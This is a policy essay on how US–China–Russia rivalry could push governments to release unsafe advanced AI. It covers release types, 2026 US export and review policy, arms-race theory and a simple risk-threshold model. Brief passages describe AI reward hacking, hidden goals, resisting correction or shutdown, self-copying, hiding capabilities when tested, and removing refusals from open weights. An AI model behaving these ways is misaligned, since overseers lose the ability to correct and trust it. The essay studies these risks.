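# Rivalry between the United States, China and Russia and the pressure to release advanced AI first

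## The decision to release an advanced AI, and the claim about motives

Rivalry between the United States, China and Russia may lead one of their governments to release an advanced AI that it has reason to think is unsafe. Advanced AI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people and can act with little supervision. Releasing it means putting it to use outside testing, whether by selling it to the public, publishing its weights (the files needed to run a model), deploying it in the military or using it inside government.

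Suppose a government has an advanced AI system nearly ready. The system did well in most tests, but in a handful it did things nobody had asked for. The testers can't explain why, and they want another six months. Meanwhile, the government's intelligence service reports that a rival is about four months from a comparable system, but none of the officials making the decision know how reliable that report is. The government can release its system now, or it can wait and perhaps come second.

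*Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes nearly this case and calls it the "suicide region". In this situation, the United States and China both understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is even more afraid of the other getting it first. The essay says they are already in this situation, which assumes a lot about what both governments believe.

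### Kinds of release, and which can be undone

Public sale is the easiest to reverse. The company usually keeps the model on its own computers and customers reach it over the internet, so the company can switch it off. By late June 2026, for example, an export control order from the US Commerce Department had forced Anthropic, a leading American developer, to withdraw its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, because of what they could do in cyberattacks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Withdrawal stops further use, but it doesn't reverse what customers have already done with a model, and it might not work on a much more capable one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a fallacy that people could always switch an AI off, since a system far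 cleverer than its makers could copy itself across the internet or persuade someone to leave it on.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) illustrates the danger with a story about two scientists. Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligent machine and wisely waits to test it, but puts the findings online, where Dr. Amoral downloads them and turns the machine on. The story is about openness in research generally, but it applies more strongly to weights because Dr. Amoral would not need to build the model.

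An army can in principle withdraw a system it has fielded, but by then commanders have planned around it and the enemy may have responded. It also seems hard to stop using a system in the middle of a war. For example, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk even as the company's Claude model was supporting American operations in Iran.

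Using an AI system only inside a government, or inside the company that built it, leaves the fewest people to notice when something goes wrong, though it looks like the mildest step because the public never uses the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which deals with companies, highlights two dangers of internal use: the system may escape human control, and a small group with privileged access may gather power that nobody outside can see or check. Both dangers would also apply to a ministry or an intelligence agency.

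### Who decides

In the opening case the government holds the system, but companies build most of the leading ones. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington put into nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. A government's decision will therefore often be about a company's product. The government may order, permit, press for or block a release, and the United States did several of these within a year.

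In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal sees the supply-chain designation as an apparent attempt to punish the company.

On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order on reviewing AI models before release, but he abruptly pulled back because he worried that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. He signed a similar order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through burdensome regulation. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models have cyber capabilities serious enough to count as "covered", according to Pillsbury, another law firm.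 Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause that rules out reading the order as a mandatory licensing scheme.

In practice, the White House soon went further than the text. Later in June it asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to a source in CNN's story *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Egypt Independent, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected that holding the model back also kept it from people who defend computer networks. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to two people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating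 access to frontier AI models* (2026), though a White House official denied that it approves releases. The White House finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until it could make sure American systems were secure, according to the Reuters story *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

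On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The American system is voluntary on paper, but for the strongest models it has at times worked more like case-by-case permission.

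Governments that do nothing are also making a decision. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP, in a story Black Belt News Network carried, that governments which let companies gamble with everyone's lives are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty". Some people in the companies would partly agree. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain everyone.

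China also relies on companies, but the state is more closely involved. Segal points to its policy of military-civil fusion, a decade-long effort to speed technologies with both civilian and military uses, including AI, to the People's Liberation Army. Since 2023, China's internet regulator has also required a security assessment before companies offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. This lets it block a public sale, but not a company's internal use of a system. In Russia, the best-known developers are Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank, and the internet company Yandex. Outsiders know much less about how Moscow would decide, but the state's stake in Sberbank suggests that the Kremlin could order or stop a release there without a new law.

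### Why the testers might be right

A system that works well can be dangerous because someone may use it to break into computer networks or to help make a weapon. This kind of misuse was the American government's stated worry about Mythos and Fable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use among four main sources of catastrophe. Another is the race itself, which can push competitors to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them.

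An AI system can also make mistakes. Rendall and colleagues note that AI may miss factors that people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries can manipulate even the best current models. Either failure could start a war if the system were advising generals during a crisis.

An advanced AI may pursue goals its developers never intended. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a scoring rule rewards the results the developers want more of. The score only approximates what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn it, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules. Even when a model behaves perfectly in training, developers can't tell from that behavior alone which goals it has, because many different goals would produce the same behavior. The difference may show only later, in a situation that training never covered.

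A capable enough system with such a goal could cause loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. A system with the wrong aim has a reason to resist correction even if it hates no one, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that loss of control requires both the ability to undermine human control and a propensity to use that ability against human intentions, and notes that a person might also direct a system to undermine control.

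Experts disagree about how likely this is, and a government may wait a long time for them to agree. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The same article quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger to humanity's survival is large or that there is none.

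More testing would help, but less than one might hope. Häggström (2025) gives several reasons in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and since GPT-4 in 2023 users have kept discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after release (compared with the 30 days in the American order). A model that can tell when it is being tested may also hide what it can do or would do. Testing itself exposes the testers to the model, which is dangerous if the model is skilled at persuasion. Häggström concludes that current testing is, strictly speaking, useless. That seems too strong, because testers learn something important when a model misbehaves, though they have reason to doubt a clean result.

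So the six extra months in the opening case might uncover a serious fault, or might end with the same people saying they are somewhat less worried. Either way, some probability of disaster would remain, and the government would have to decide whether that probability was below its risk threshold, the highest probability at which it still prefers releasing now to waiting.

### The claim about motives

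One view is that governments would usually decide to release an advanced AI out of panic, arrogance or greed. Panic is fear of a rival that exceeds the evidence or cuts short the weighing of alternatives. Arrogance is more confidence in one's own control, skill or lead than the evidence supports. Greed is wanting more power or profit than security requires, and being willing to accept danger to get it. Each motive is excessive by definition, so anyone who makes this claim is criticizing governments as well as explaining their decisions.

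Nobody appears to have published the claim in exactly these words. Häggström comes closest. He asks why the heads of AI companies continue, and rules out ignorance because they have talked openly about the risk of extinction. He suggests four reasons: a belief that someone else will do it if they don't, a belief that it is important for humanity that their company gets there first, a macho "we can handle it" culture, and short-term market incentives. The macho culture is arrogance almost by definition, and the market incentives come close to greed. But the belief that someone else will do it may be accurate, and a person who acts on it needn't be panicking. Häggström is also writing about companies, and he warns that guessing at other people's psychology is fraught.

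Other writers make parts of the claim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists profit, national security and our tendency to believe whatever lets us think well of ourselves. The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* blames the greed, vanity and lust for power of the people who control AI. *Ethical AI*, a teaching page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, describes panic after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, but among American technology companies and investors rather than in a government. The danger can also be described without assuming that anyone is frightened, vain or greedy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defines it as developers or states racing for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

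A much older version of the idea appears in Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, where Athenian envoys tell the Spartans that Athens acquired its empire and won't give it up because of fear, honor and interest. Later writers turned these three motives into a general account of why people fight, and *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on unmanned warfare, uses them that way. The envoys, however, were excusing Athens by arguing that anyone in its place would have done the same. The modern version uses similar motives to condemn rather than excuse, so fear becomes panic and interest becomes greed. Honor and arrogance match less well, since honor is a wish for standing and arrogance is a mistake about one's own abilities.

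The international relations scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter, quoted in an essay from the American think tank FPRI (2017), finds the three motives an old-fashioned view of human nature. The view's age seems a weak objection. A more serious one is that the motives are so broad that they can be made to fit almost any state action after the fact.

The claim about AI can escape that objection only if its parts are tested separately. A few well-documented cases would establish that panic, arrogance and greed occur among people who make decisions about AI. It is harder to show that these motives cause the decision to release. The test is whether the government would still have released the AI if the motive were absent and everything else were the same. In the opening case, the head of government may be terrified, but if the calmest adviser in the room also recommends release, the terror does not explain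 the decision.

"Usually" is a claim about frequency, so supporting it requires a count of decisions and a rule for which ones to include. The count can't include only releases that went badly, because those are the ones in which people look for a vice. It should also include times when a government under the same pressure held back, to see whether the motives were any weaker. In 2026 the United States both yielded to such pressure and held back. In May the president shelved an order on reviewing new models because he feared losing ground, but by the end of June his administration had forced one company's best models off the market and restricted another's. Neither episode matches the opening case, in which the system is doubtful and the rival is four months behind. No government has publicly faced that situation yet, so a count has to rely on older technologies, especially nuclear weapons.

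## What an arms race is, and whether the AI rivalry is one

Older arms races are a good guide to AI only if the AI rivalry works the way they did. Journalists call almost any competition between countries an arms race, but scholars of war use the term only when four conditions are met: the parties are rivals, their purpose is military, they build up military power unusually fast, and each side is reacting to the other. The strategist Colin Gray set out much the same conditions in *The Arms Race Phenomenon* (1971).

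The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War passes all four. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete. Germany began building its own, and in 1908 raised the pace to four big ships a year. The British government feared that German shipyards were secretly ahead of schedule, so its 1909 program provided for eight big ships.

The test people most often forget is reaction. Two countries may both arm quickly for unrelated reasons, and then neither can slow the other by slowing down itself. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who studied the causes of war in the 1930s, wrote the idea as two equations:

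dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here x and y are the two countries' arms, and the left-hand sides are how fast those arms grow. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while m and n measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The terms g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbor. If ab is larger than mn, the reactions outweigh the costs and the buildup grows without limit. If b is zero, the second country is ignoring the first, so the two aren't racing each other, however fast their arms grow.

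Nobody can measure these numbers for AI, but they help to state what people disagree about. Let x be American AI and y Chinese AI. If China builds AI mostly for its own reasons (a large h and a small b), its pace will change little whether the United States speeds up or slows down. If b is large, American decisions will affect China's pace a great deal.

### Competition for customers, and races that end

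Companies also react quickly to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other's releases closely, but they compete for customers, and the loser faces financial loss rather than military defeat. AI is hard to classify because a company can sell the same model to an accounting firm and an army. A country that invests heavily in AI for its factories will end up with technology its military can use, even if it didn't intend to.

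An ordinary arms race also has no finishing line. A navy that was slightly behind in 1910 was only slightly weaker, and it could try to catch up the next year. The race to put a person on the Moon had a finishing line, and coming second was worth much less. Whether the AI rivalry has one depends on whether the first state to build advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others.

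The most likely route to such a lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, treats it as a spectrum. AI companies have used AI to write code for years, while models that build their successors without any human help are not yet possible but may be near. Policymakers in Washington disagree about whether that last step would give the front-runner a decisive lead or whether its effects would arrive gradually. Rendall and colleagues mention another reason to doubt that the lead would be decisive, which is that spies might steal whatever the front-runner had built. The possibility can influence governments even while the question is unsettled, because a head of government who sees even a fair chance of a decisive lead will dislike coming second much more than one who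 sees none.

### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race even if all of them only want to be safe. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each gathers power in case of attack. That makes its neighbors less secure, since they can't be sure what the power is for, and they respond by gathering more of their own. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950.

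In 1978 Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, doesn't threaten neighboring countries because it can't be used to invade them. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and offensive and defensive weapons look the same.

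Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid, so that engineers can fix them. China's grid uses some of the same software. Chinese officials hear about the model but can't see who is using it, and they know it could also find flaws to exploit in an attack. They order an equivalent from their own developers and have spies look for ways into American networks in case China needs to retaliate. American investigators find the intruders and conclude that China was planning an attack. Washington then pays for a stronger model and allows less time to test it. Both countries are now less safe, even though a cautious official would not have advised against any of these steps.

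AI looks dangerous by Jervis's measures. As the power grid example shows, the same model can be used for defense or offense with a different instruction. Rendall and colleagues add that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often far off. It is less clear that AI favors attack. Some analysts worry that it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would threaten a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that such methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome.

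Something like the dilemma already affects relations between Washington and Beijing. In *The Defensive Aggressor*, Chan (2026) writes that many policymakers in Washington regard tariffs, export controls and arms sales to Taiwan as necessary responses to an increasingly assertive China. The title refers to Beijing, whose search for stability Chan sees as a source of uncertainty for everyone else.

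### The United States

American leaders treat China as a rival. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary under President Biden, called it the "pacing threat", the country against which the Pentagon measures its plans. Asia Times quotes him as explaining that only China can challenge the United States economically, technologically, politically and militarily.

They also talk openly about a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, a common name for advanced AI. The Manhattan Project was the crash program that built the first atomic bombs. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the USCC's staff, describes a contest over AI that will shape the global balance of power for decades. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The White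 House called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and presented global dominance in AI as the goal.

The military purpose is harder to establish. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That is a lot for software but very little compared with what those companies spend. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. So the American buildup is extremely fast, but unlike in the naval race, most of the money comes from investors who expect to profit from sales.

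### Chip controls

Export controls are the part of American AI policy that most resembles an arms race, because they are meant to limit a rival's strength. Training and running the best models takes huge numbers of specialized chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that Chinese commentators then asked why China, which had had a national AI plan for five years, wasn't making such breakthroughs.

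American policy has both tightened and loosened since then. The Biden administration tightened the rules in 2023, but in December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful though not top-of-the-line chip, under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such loosening as a sign that the government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing. It would be odd for a country in a naval arms race to sell its rival steel for battleships.

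Chinese developers also got around the controls. They could legally rent American chips in data centers outside China, and smugglers brought others into the country. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records shipping to China. Some of that gap has innocent explanations, since China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it sent them, and many of the servers are ordinary ones. But the servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia cost around $400,000 each on average, and they argue that only AI servers sell for that much.

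Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found evidence in the models themselves. A model's training begins from starting values that leave traces in its published weights. Unemployment Labs recovered those traces and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. Earlier models from the same companies matched an older generation of chips. The match shows which kind of chip generated the starting values, and the same kind likely did the training, though this is not certain.

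On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a much stricter rule. According to Rhodium Group, it stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centers without a license, adds license requirements for five countries with a high risk of smuggling, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium Group considers it the biggest technology-control move of Trump's second term.

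Supporters of tight controls, including Anthropic, argue that the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power. They also say that it can slow its AI development only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, replies that tighter controls would push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Both companies have money at stake. Huang is in effect arguing that b is large, at least for chips, and there is some evidence for this. Beijing has discouraged its companies from relying on American chips, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has sped up its plans. By October 2026 China had also introduced its own AI export controls, though the newsletter AI Safety in China judged that they did not mean the end of open weights.

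### How large the gap is

The United States is far ahead of China in AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make roughly 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. This means Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia this year. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, mainly because China can't buy the machines that print the densest chips.

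The gap in the computing power that each country can use is smaller, since Chinese companies also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. Rhodium Group projects how the ratio would change under two policies. If Trump lets China rent computing power through large American cloud companies, the American advantage peaks at seven to one in 2027 and falls to either five or three to one by 2030. With strict enforcement, it reaches twelve to one in 2027 and either seventeen or five to one in 2030. The lower 2030 figure in each case assumes that China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. The American advantage in 2030 would therefore be about the same under strict controls if Huawei succeeds as under lenient controls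 if it doesn't. Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two policies is most likely.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip figures. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that China had largely erased it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports both views and the excitement over GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights that could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. That comparison somewhat overstates China's position, because Anthropic had stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the administration was still debating how to let it release them.

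The models are close partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies are now trying to stop it. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. The rival in the opening case is four months from a comparable system, which is somewhat closer than most recent estimates put China. Those estimates are based on models that outsiders can test, and neither side knows for certain what the other has withheld.

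### China

China's government set out its AI ambitions in July 2017 in the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan came two months after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player of the board game Go. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

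China's more recent policy is about using AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China's AI should be strongly oriented toward applications. That August the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. USCC argues that open models help with this because factories, logistics networks and robot makers can adopt them cheaply. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Choyleva (2026) thinks China can try to build the best models and spread AI widely at the same time.

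None of this looks much like a rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to build it before the United States. They also see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models, which would be strange for the government to allow if it believed that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else.

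Some evidence, mostly from companies, supports the other side. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence at a conference in September 2025. Four Chinese developers apparently made an effort to get Blackwell chips. A secret state program would not appear in public statements, but a large one would need a great many chips, and China is short of them.

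China is developing AI partly for military use, but it is hard to estimate how much. Its 2019 defense white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and military-civil fusion gives the army a way to use what companies build. China meets the rivalry and speed criteria for an arms race, and partly meets the military one. It is clearly reacting to the United States on chips, but much less clearly on superintelligence.

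### How careful Chinese developers are

Many Americans argue that the United States must not slow down because Chinese developers won't take safety seriously. The most striking evidence for this view comes from SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. For nine models, about 1 percent, that result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

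That is a poor record, but the count covers only published results, and the companies may have run tests without publishing them. A count of releases can also give a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and this one includes years when few developers anywhere published such results. It also didn't include American companies for comparison. They would surely do better, but perhaps not as well as one might expect. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of thirty leading AI agents, built mainly in the United States and China. The developers of only four had published a safety document specific to the agent.

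Chinese companies also work under rules that American ones mostly don't. No Chinese company reached the top three in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades leading developers, but the reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, such as labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. They thought these practices gave Chinese firms stronger basic accountability than Western firms on some measures.

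Chinese officials used to concentrate on content and social stability, but their concerns have widened. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, points to the February 2025 launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun building a standard safety test for models, whose targets include data leaks and invented answers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers another round of tests, which companies can register for. In September the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 explicitly added loss of control to its list of risks.

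Then, in the autumn, several companies changed what they do. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, lists the changes:

- Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders of the most serious risks. No major Chinese AI company had done that before.
- DeepSeek had outsiders examine whether people could lose control of V4 Pro.
- Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of cyberattacks.
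- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed.

Around the start of December, DeepSeek also published a risk policy with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a story in the state-run Global Times.

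These few weeks of good behavior follow several years of very little, and Thorbecke doubts they will be enough. Published weights remain a particular weakness. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that their popularity exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Moonshot's approach of leaving out the dangerous ability should hold up better, though further training might restore some of it.

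Even so, the changes weaken the claim that China will never be careful. Thorbecke suggests that a party obsessed with control has little reason to let machines run out of control, a motive that doesn't require much trust in Beijing's goodwill. That seems plausible, although the party might care less about a dangerous system it planned to use only on foreigners.

### Russia

The most famous line about the AI race comes from Vladimir Putin, who told students in September 2017 that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He went on to say, in a passage that is rarely quoted, that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. On 26 November 2026, at Sberbank's annual AI Journey conference, he said again that the countries that lead in AI will be masters of the world. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) also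 reports a more defensive worry, that someone abroad could press a button and everything in Russia would stop working.

Much of what Putin proposed that day follows from this fear of dependence. Vedomosti's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) covers his remarks on "sovereign" models, meaning AI that Russia itself controls. He also suggested that the state and business work together to build data centers quickly, and said that AI could help make up for Russia's limited population. In RIA Novosti's *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (2026), he says that models that only answered questions a couple of years ago now plan work and correct their own mistakes.

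Russia is too far behind to compete for the lead. If the United States and China have 90 percent of the performance of the large chip clusters, all other countries together have about 10 percent. Segal names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as the middle powers of AI and leaves out Russia. Even Russia's best developers have relied on foreign work. In early 2025 Yandex started training its top model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen.

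Russia does seem to be in an AI arms race with the Ukrainian army. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and both have responded with software that lets a drone keep following a target after it loses the link. Each side copies or counters what the other does within months. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and choose targets using AI. Its AI ran on a small Nvidia computer inside a Chinese module. The drone contest meets every criterion for an arms race, but it doesn't yet involve anything like advanced AI.

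Russia is behind, but it still matters to the decision to release. It can download the weights of a Chinese model and use the model for military purposes without building its own. A government that is losing ground, and that believes Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, may also be less willing to wait for testing.

### A race, or a story about one

The case for calling the American–Chinese contest a race is that each country wants to lead, AI is advancing very quickly, and a lead could bring great military power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety. On this view, it hardly matters whether Chinese leaders talk about superintelligence today, since they could change their minds once they see it working.

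Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, had warned against this way of talking in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished three dangers: participants in a race might cut corners on safety, the winner might misuse the power, and talk of a race might do harm even if no race existed. Officials who believe they are in a race see other countries as enemies and find it harder to talk to them about shared risks.

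Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this conclusion, largely agree with it. They add that some of those actors believe the story, while others, including technology companies that gain from it, may be exaggerating the threat. Their main fear is that China may not be racing now but may feel forced to start if the story takes hold, in which case American talk would be raising b in Richardson's model.

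I find this persuasive about superintelligence and less so about AI as a whole.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued that "arms" was the wrong word because military spending on AI was a small part of defense budgets and AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. He still warned that armies could fall into a security dilemma and rush systems into service before testing them properly, because each would worry that the other was about to do the same. The spending figures are now out of date, but this risk doesn't depend on large budgets.

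In a 2023 article in *Time*, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objected to the idea of winning the race. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. One person considers sprinting because somebody else might sprint first and less carefully, but if the ice breaks, everyone falls in. In an ordinary arms race, matching a rival's buildup at least protects a country from that rival. If the main danger is losing control of AI, a second country racing only adds to it. How far this applies depends on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree about that.

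The past decade suggests that the United States and China each react to the other's advances, and that these reactions can be out of proportion to the cause. AlphaGo only played a board game, but it shook China. Washington became anxious in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained with much less computing power than the leading American models. Commentators again made comparisons to Sputnik, as Curtis (2026) recalls in *Beyond the Frontier*. The American chip controls gave Beijing a much more concrete reason to respond than any speech about winning.

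Signs that China had joined a race to superintelligence could include its companies no longer publishing their best weights, the government restricting AI exports, and the strongest systems staying inside the country. China did a little of each in the autumn of 2026. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, Zhipu released weights in stages, and Beijing introduced export controls. Each step has an innocent explanation, and the companies cite safety. But an American official who already believed in the race could read these steps as proof of it.

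## How rivalry can make a careful government accept danger

A government can judge the risks correctly and still release a dangerous AI system, because waiting is dangerous too. A rival may release its own system first, and that system might cause a disaster or leave the rival in charge. A careful government would weigh the two dangers. The simple model below illustrates this comparison with four numbers. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of them.

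### The risk threshold

Take the government from the opening case, whose testers want six more months. Score its possible outcomes from 0, a disaster, to 1, being the first to release a system that works safely. The four numbers are:

- p, the probability that releasing now causes a disaster
- q, the probability that the rival releases first if the government waits
- r, the probability that the rival's release causes a disaster
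- v, the value to the government of a world in which the rival came first and nothing went wrong

If the government releases now, it gets 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, so releasing is worth 1 − p on average.

If it waits, the rival may not move. In that case, which has probability 1 − q, the testers finish, the government releases safely and it gets 1. With probability q the rival does move. The world then escapes disaster with probability 1 − r, and the government gets v. Waiting is therefore worth

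(1 − q) + q(1 − r)v

Releasing now is better if 1 − p is larger than this, which rearranges to

p < q[1 − (1 − r)v]

The right-hand side is the risk threshold. The part in square brackets is how much the government expects to lose if the rival goes first, and q is the probability that it does.

Suppose officials think there is an even chance that the rival will go first (q = 0.5). They put the danger of the rival's system at 20 percent (r = 0.2) and think coming second would be half as good as winning (v = 0.5). The threshold is then 30 percent, so the government would prefer to release a system that had a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster.

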